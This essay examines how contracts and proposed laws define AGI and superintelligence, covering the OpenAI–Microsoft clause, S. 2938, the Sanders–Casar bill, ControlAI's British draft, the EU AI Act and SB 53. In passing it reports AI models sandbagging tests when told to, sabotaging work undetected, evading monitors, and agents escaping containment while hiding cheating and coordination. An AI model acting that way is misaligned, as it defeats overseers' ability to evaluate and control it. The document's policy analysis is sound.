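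Both chief executives had criticized the concept of AGI before they signed. Nadella had dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10%. In August 2025, according to The Decoder, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". Late that year, he said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that it hadn't changed the world much. The February statement describes the revenue share as unchanged, so his remark evidently had no effect on the contract.

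### Fixed terms instead

Two months after confirming that the definition of AGI was unchanged, the companies stopped making their payments depend on it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence for models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue.

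| Version | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | The charter's definition | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence would not cover it |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work, plus the ability to earn about $100 billion for early investors | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence would not cover it, though Microsoft later described its rights as running through 2030 |
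| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | The revenue share, Microsoft's exclusivity and its research rights would end |
| April 2026 | No definition needed for payments | Nobody | Nothing that the companies have announced |

Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, and Quartz (2026) explains that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI to work out its obligations. They are clearly right about the payments, but the April announcement doesn't mention Microsoft's rights to research methods, so part of the old trigger could survive in the unpublished text. When OpenAI's president welcomed the "AGI era" that September, no revenue payment depended on whether he was right.

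Reuters compares the old clause with catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass the risk of a hurricane or a pandemic to investors. Early bonds had vague terms, and after a 2008 hurricane a reinsurer and its bondholders disputed for five years what theirs covered. Newer bonds tend to pay out on something easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Neither side can influence the wind speed, though it is a less accurate measure of the damage. A calendar date is even easier to agree on.

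The change probably came partly from a belief that AGI was close. Altman had told CNBC earlier in the year that OpenAI wasn't making new deals that stop at AGI, because AGI was a "near-term thing". The companies also said they wanted simplicity and predictability, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would have wanted to know whether a fifth of its revenue would keep going to Microsoft. OpenAI may not have given up the term entirely, since Amazon's contribution to its $110 billion fundraising reportedly could depend on OpenAI either achieving AGI or listing its shares, though Amazon and OpenAI could at least agree on whether a listing had happened.

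### The promise to stop competing

The charter also commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that the last stage of development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

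OpenAI doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the promise, and the charter was still on its website in late June 2026. But the principles it published that April leave the promise out, and Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman wrote on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Anyone who believes that would hesitate to help a single rival finish first, however careful the rival was, so it would be unwise to rely on the promise.

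It is also unclear how anyone would know that the condition had been met. OpenAI would have to judge that a competitor was both safety-conscious and ahead. Shane Legg gives minimal AGI a better-than-even chance within two years, but minimal AGI isn't the charter's AGI, and his forecast isn't specifically about Google DeepMind. If "success" means building AGI first, and four companies are equally likely to do so, each has at most a 25% chance even if AGI is certain to arrive within two years. The typical trigger would then never apply to a close race, the situation that worried OpenAI. If "success" means building AGI at all, several companies could each have a better-than-even chance, but OpenAI would probably be one of them and could deny that anyone was ahead. And if Altman was right that OpenAI has already built AGI, no competitor can build it first.

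OpenAI stood to gain under the Microsoft contract by declaring that it had AGI, but under its charter it would lose by admitting that a rival was about to build AGI. Microsoft could withhold its approval of OpenAI's restructuring until it got better terms. No rival signed the charter, so none has an obvious way to enforce it.

Competition law is another obstacle. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements and does not establish that they made such an agreement. Still, a company that actually stopped competing to help a rival would give such plaintiffs a much better case.

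OpenAI now favours cooperation that lets every company stay in business. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that by mid-September OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman were promoting shared limits in late November. Those limits wouldn't require any company to step aside either, or anyone to decide which company was closest to AGI.

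### Why a regulator's position is different

The history of the clause fits Helen Toner's argument that "AGI" was a more useful term when AGI seemed far off. The word caused the companies little trouble in 2019, but by 2025 they were fighting over it. This history is good evidence against letting a company trigger a large payment to itself by announcing that it has reached a milestone nobody has agreed how to measure. The expert panel might have worked if it had a published test to apply, but the companies dropped the trigger before anyone used it, so there is no way to know.

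A regulator wouldn't keep a fifth of a company's revenue by finding that its model had crossed a threshold. It could also run its own test of a narrower ability than AGI, as the AI Security Institute did with its simulated company network. But developers would usually want their models to fall below the threshold, so the regulator would have to worry less about premature declarations and more about models that deliberately do badly on the test, as GPT-6 Astra did when told to.

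The companies' solution wouldn't help a regulator much, however. OpenAI and Microsoft could replace AGI with fixed dates, 2030 and 2032, because they mainly needed to know who would be paid and for how long. A safety rule has to take effect when a system becomes dangerous, and nobody knows that date in advance, so a legislature that avoids the word "AGI" still has to find something else to measure.

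## Can a law define superintelligence?

By the end of 2026, legislators had introduced at least three bills that define superintelligence, two in the US Congress and one in the British Parliament. One bill would have the government study superintelligence, and the other two would make building it punishable by prison.

None of these bills is likely to become law soon. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 in September 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no progress since the Senate referred it to a committee. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass because Republicans control Congress. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced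 ControlAI's bill as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government called it the wrong approach.

Both bans respond to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The drafters had to turn those fears into wording a court could apply.

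### The Hawley–Blumenthal definition

Under S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, AI counts as superintelligence only if it has all of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adapting.
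- It can potentially change or improve itself "in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which would put humanity at serious and novel risk.

A system must meet all three conditions, which excludes a chess program, because it has no breadth, and a chatbot that only answers one question at a time. But under S. 2938 the system only has to match people, not far outperform them as in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Most writers would call a system that matches people AGI. The bill also leaves open which humans to compare the machine with.

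This matters less than it might, because the bill does not ban superintelligence. Its requirements apply to any developer who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over its code, training data or model weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Deploying a model without taking part would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would use the results to help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence, and would propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

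If an official read the definition of superintelligence too broadly, the department might study a system that didn't need studying. Other loose terms in the bill are tolerable for the same reason. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its operators' instructions, which would cover a chatbot that ignored an instruction to keep its answers short. Such a broad definition does little harm in a programme that collects data, but it would be absurd in a criminal law.

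### How the Sanders–Casar definition changed

Sanders and Casar first described their plan in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from 3 September 2026. A system would count as superintelligence if it could match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

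The comparison with people follows S. 2938 so closely that the sponsors probably borrowed it. But they made the definition easier to meet by changing "most" to "a broad range of" and dropping the additional requirement of long autonomous operation or self-modification. People could go to prison for building something that meets the new definition, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal had used the earlier wording to describe a subject for study.

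OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the summary, and the company's president thought it was AGI. Under the summary's wording, a system that matches people at a broad range of tasks is superintelligence, so he was arguably describing a product that the bill would ban. Prosecutors could use a declaration of AGI as evidence under the bill, although the same declaration would have saved OpenAI money under its old contract with Microsoft.

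The bill the sponsors introduced on 23 September seems narrower on this point. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also refers to AI that exceeds human cognition. If these descriptions follow the text closely, a system that only equals human performance no longer meets the definition. The clause about disempowering humanity now also covers destroying it.

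But the introduced bill also contains a much wider prohibition, which the summary left out. According to Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason, it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The deployment ban covers use inside a company. The bill lists six such characteristics, beginning with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Roll Call, others include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

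A separate pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls a "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But no laboratory can test for superintelligence as it can for the materials that American nuclear law controls, such as plutonium and enriched uranium.

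Some people who work on AI support the bill anyway, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who wrote statements in its favour. Gary Marcus's *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* responds to the September announcement. He opposed a permanent ban that applied only to the United States, but could accept a temporary pause, perhaps for years, and wanted an AI agency. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

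### ControlAI's bill for Britain

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the group wrote its text with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The bill Sobel introduced may differ in detail from ControlAI's May 2026 draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

The draft defines an AI system as superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This definition doesn't compare machines with people.

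This definition comes much closer to what supporters of a ban fear. It would allow a machine that won every mathematics prize but couldn't threaten anybody, and might ban one that was mediocre at most things but could shut down the army's communications. It also fits the idea that the point of no return depends on a system's opponents as well as on the system. Strangely, the same software could then stop being superintelligent because the police had secured their computers. The definition is also hard on developers, who can't test a model against the intelligence services' secret defences.

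Lawyers could dispute the definition's wording in several ways. "Circumvent" is much weaker than "neutralise", because ordinary fraudsters circumvent the police every day. The list of authorities is joined by "and", so a defence lawyer could argue that a system has to be able to overcome all four, while a prosecutor would say that the police are enough. The definition also doesn't require the system to act on its own. If a hostile government used a model to disable British police networks, the model could count as superintelligent on a literal reading. A court would probably look to the purpose of the law and avoid that reading, but the draft does require independent action in its list of precursor skills, so someone could argue that the definition omits it deliberately.

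The draft would restrict AI before it becomes superintelligent by regulating three kinds of precursor. Precursor resources are inputs such as computing power, and the largest suppliers would have to record who uses them. Precursor skills are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, all without meaningful human direction. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data, against material improvements in these skills. The only precursor accelerant is automated AI research, which the draft would ban outright.

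A person who intentionally or recklessly develops superintelligence, or who intentionally works on automated AI research, could go to prison for life. A company could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and its models would normally be destroyed.

The British draft's ban on automated AI research applies only to systems that act with "material autonomy". A system doesn't meet that definition if a person has specified or approved its objectives, designs and methods before each important stage. A company could therefore avoid the ban by letting AI do nearly all the work and having an employee approve each stage in advance. The Sanders–Casar bill has no obvious equivalent exemption, because it bans the capacity to automate research rather than the activity. A laboratory supervised in this way could be legal under the British draft and illegal under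 the American bill.

### Testing the Astra models against each definition

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, is a good test case. Where results for it are missing, some are available for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which came out about two months earlier.

| Wording | Evidence | Do the Astra models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long autonomous operation (Hawley–Blumenthal) | GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network without help, in a median of 15.4 hours | Probably |
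| Matches people across most domains or tasks (Hawley–Blumenthal) | GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on research-level mathematics and 41.4% on office automation | Depends on which people and how one counts tasks |
| Could modify itself to escape oversight (Hawley–Blumenthal) | GPT-6 Astra sometimes sabotaged its work undetected when testers told it to | Unclear |
| Matches people across a broad range of domains or tasks (Sanders–Casar summary) | Strong results in mathematics, security, programming and unfamiliar puzzle games | Very probably |
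| Beats people in most domains or tasks (Sanders–Casar as introduced, according to Stan) | The same results | Open to argument |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity (Sanders–Casar) | The simulated network had no active defenders | No good evidence that they could |
| Any one precursor characteristic (Sanders–Casar) | Successful hacking, and evasion of monitors in tests | Yes, on a literal reading |
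| Could seriously damage British security by overcoming the authorities (ControlAI) | The same network test | Probably not, unless "circumvent" has a very broad meaning |
| A precursor skill (ControlAI) | Breaking into networks without human direction | Yes |

Even the first row is debatable. Fifteen hours is a long time for software to work without help, but a defence lawyer could argue that breaking into one network is a narrow objective in a closed environment.

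"Most domains or tasks" is harder to apply, because the answer depends on how someone divides up human work. Suppose there are ten domains and a hundred tasks, and seventy of the tasks belong to four of the domains. A system that masters only those four domains can do 70% of the tasks but works in only 40% of the domains. The word "or" suggests that 70% of the tasks is enough. But there is no official list of tasks, so someone could count programming as fifty tasks and nursing as one.

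The office automation score doesn't help much either, because there is no human score to compare it with. Astra might well beat a randomly chosen adult at most cognitive tasks, but it might lose at many of them to a specialist in each. Dean Ball expected a ban to cover some future model that he thought wouldn't be inherently dangerous. Under the September summary's wording, a prosecutor could already have brought a case over an existing model.

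The self-modification test contains both "potentially" and "could plausibly", so it covers a model that might change itself to escape control, even if nobody has shown that it ever did. A model that writes software can help to write its own successor, and a developer could give the model access to the program that runs it. The rule about systems that someone could "easily" modify widens the test further. It also suggests that a developer couldn't rely on safeguards that were easy to remove, which is probably right, since the AI Security Institute switched off Astra's safeguards for its tests.

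Anyone applying the definitions also has to decide what counts as a single system. Axios reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during the exercise that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face, and that they hid their cheating and coordination. S. 2938 defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool". A thousand copies of one model might fit that definition, but a marketplace of agents from dozens of companies, the kind of AGI that Tomašev and colleagues expect, probably wouldn't.

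### Would the ban cover today's AI?

Schlangen's main objection to the Sanders–Casar bill is that it would outlaw AI that leading companies already make. Schlangen bases this on the precursor clause and on the sponsors' words. In their press release, Sanders and Casar described today's models as able to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned characteristics.

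The charge is convincing about hacking, because Astra's break-ins are hard to describe any other way, but it is weaker about research. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and accepts that people could debate whether this is a "great" acceleration. Schlangen thinks the word "automate" settles the matter. But a phrase in a press release doesn't determine what a statute means. A court might take "automate the process" to mean the whole process, and Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August.

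The ban on possession could cover many people outside the companies. Anyone who had downloaded an open model that was good at hacking would possess a system with a precursor characteristic, whether or not they used it to hack.

Sanders and Casar don't seem to have answered the charge directly. In September, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. He is right about the pause, which depends on the number of operations used to train a model, but the precursor clause doesn't appear to have a minimum size. According to the summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as unauthorised cyberattacks, so a developer might be able to make a model legal by changing it. This could work for weapons advice, but the ability to do AI research would be much harder to remove because it depends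 on programming, mathematics and experimental design, which people also use for many other tasks.

The sponsors could also say that the bill is meant to cover today's best models. In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to this bill. He also suggested a "skinny bill" on RSI alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. If he wants to stop AI from improving AI now, a clause that affects companies now is consistent with that goal. But most of the bill's immediate effect would then fall on AI that nobody would call superintelligent, which a voter who knew only its title wouldn't expect.

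ControlAI's draft avoids part of this problem. Having a precursor skill isn't an offence, and people in Britain could keep using Astra unless a court found it superintelligent. The legal risk falls on whoever makes the next model. Astra broke into a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to break into, and almost any expert would call that a material improvement in hacking. Under the draft, a court would presume that the work had created a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The developer would then have to show that it had considered the risk and acted as a reasonable developer would.

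The draft covers only activities in the United Kingdom, though it also covers directing or controlling them from abroad. OpenAI could train such a model in Texas without breaking the law if no substantial part of the work took place in Britain. Google DeepMind would find the law harder to avoid because its headquarters are in London. ControlAI wants the law to be a first step towards an international agreement, and the draft requires the government to seek one.

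### Laws that use neither term

Legislators have regulated powerful AI without mentioning AGI or superintelligence. The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. If a model has "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares AI with other AI, so nobody has to choose which humans to compare it with. It also means the leading models will always qualify, even if none of them is dangerous. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can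 add a model below that threshold based on factors such as its benchmark results or number of users.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. These categories cover much of what people fear from superintelligence, but enforcing the law doesn't require proof that a system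 is more intelligent than any human. Penalties are civil, up to $1 million per violation.

Both laws decide whom to regulate largely by counting training operations. A developer can work out the total before training starts, and no other proposed threshold is as easy to apply in advance. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Reaching 10²⁶ takes ten times as many chips over the same period, or about nine and a half months with the same chips. An inspector can check the chips, the electricity and the records.

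The thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred, however, so a single model can be unlawful under one and unregulated under another. Take a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations:

| Rule | Threshold in operations | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | More than 10²⁴ | Nobody may train it |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ or more | Developers must pause work on it |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The developer has extra duties unless it can rebut the presumption |
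| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | It isn't a "frontier model" |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ | It needn't go through the testing programme |

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the last two rows. He said these included some that advanced the frontier. If he counts the same stages of training as the Californian law, a model could be the most capable in the world without being a "frontier model" under that law. S. 2938 would exempt the same models from testing. One larger model would be enough to bring Anthropic under both measures, but regulators would still see much less of the smaller ones.

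Kaplan gave only an upper limit, so his statement doesn't show how many of the models fall below 10²⁵. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had usually been too high. Outsiders are evidently bad at estimating a model's size from its performance, so a regulator would need access to the developer's records.

A fixed computing threshold would also eventually miss systems as capable as those it once covered. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 did has halved about every nine months. If the computing needed for frontier abilities fell at the same rate, abilities that take 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in two and a half years and 10²⁴ in five. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ now, as MIRI proposes, would delay this problem but restrict many harmless models.

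The drafts provide different ways to update their definitions as AI advances. The US energy secretary could propose a new definition to replace 10²⁶, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it by resolution. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In ControlAI's draft, ministers could add new precursor skills by regulation if Parliament approved. A threshold that is easier to change stays useful longer, but it leaves companies less certain about which rules will apply to a model they start planning today.

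Counting operations works best for deciding who has to submit to testing. S. 2938 uses it this way, and the EU in effect does too. If the threshold is too low, a company spends money testing a harmless model. An operation count is a poor basis for a permanent ban because it can't show that a model is dangerous.

### How vague can a criminal law be?

Defenders of a ban can fairly point out that statutes often use terms they don't define. America's main antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits contracts "in restraint of trade" without defining the phrase, and violators can face up to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld criminal charges under the act in *Nash v. United States* (1913), observing that people often have to judge matters of degree at their own risk. Over the following century, courts worked out which agreements were illegal, and prosecutors now bring criminal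 charges mainly for clear violations such as price-fixing.

Britain's manslaughter law is an even closer comparison. A doctor whose negligence kills a patient is guilty of manslaughter if the negligence was "gross", and the maximum sentence is life, as it would be under ControlAI's draft. The law has no formula for "gross", and a jury decides whether the conduct was bad enough to be a crime. In *R v Misra* (2004), two doctors argued that this test was too uncertain, but the Court of Appeal rejected their argument.

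But in a manslaughter case somebody has died, and the jury can examine what the doctor did. Someone could commit the offence of developing superintelligence without harming anyone or finishing the system. The jury would have to imagine what the system might have become and whether the armed forces could have stopped it.

American courts have objected to something similar. A federal law lengthened the sentences of people who had earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and estimate its risk. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck the provision down as too vague, but said it did not generally doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did.

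By that reasoning, Congress could probably punish someone who knowingly released a model that posed a substantial risk of a serious cyberattack, because a jury could hear how the model performed in tests. A ban on any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence looks more vulnerable because it requires a prediction about an imaginary system. The Sanders–Casar bill lists six characteristics, however, so its clause is less vague than the phrase suggests. If the list is exhaustive, the sponsors could delete "could lead to" without narrowing the ban.

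Courts also worry less about vagueness when a law punishes only people who knew what they were doing. But the Sanders–Casar bill and ControlAI's draft both cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Under ControlAI's draft, a person who is "partly responsible" for a company's offence has committed it too. An engineer who wrote some of the training code would have to prove that they didn't intend the offence, couldn't reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps. The court would consider the engineer's role only when passing sentence.

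British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. They can interpret it narrowly, or declare it incompatible with human rights law and leave Parliament to respond. A prosecutor relying on an unclear law would still have trouble persuading a jury.

Courts clarify open-ended legal terms by deciding cases, but supporters of a ban want to prevent superintelligence from ever being built. Antitrust judges could take decades to clarify the law because the economy survived when unlawful cartels raised prices. If MIRI is right that a failure with the first uncontrollable system would be final, nobody would be left to refine the definition afterwards. Courts could learn only from prosecutions over weaker systems, which least resemble what the law is meant to prevent.

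A legislature can avoid much of this by keeping the vague term away from the crime. It can give a regulator the broad job of preventing superintelligence and punish people for breaking specific rules that the regulator sets. Training above a stated size without a licence is a rule that a company can understand and a jury can apply. ControlAI's draft has some offences of this sort, including a failure to take the precautions that ministers prescribe. (In the May version, the clause that sets the fine refers to the wrong subsection, so Parliament would have to correct it before anyone could rely on it.)

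The draft's emergency directions go further. A minister who reasonably believes that a model's capability, such as hacking, has reached a level that threatens national security can order the developer to stop a particular activity for up to six months, even if the developer has broken no law. The order must identify the activity and give the evidence. A developer who ignores it could face two years in prison.

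The minister still has to make a difficult judgement about danger, but the order states what is illegal, so the developer doesn't have to guess. A minister could also abuse the power by using it against a company for political reasons. The draft requires the minister to consider less restrictive measures, and to review the evidence and explain to Parliament before renewing an order. The draft would have allowed the government to act on the results of the Astra tests, at least against a developer working in Britain, without proving that Astra was superintelligent.
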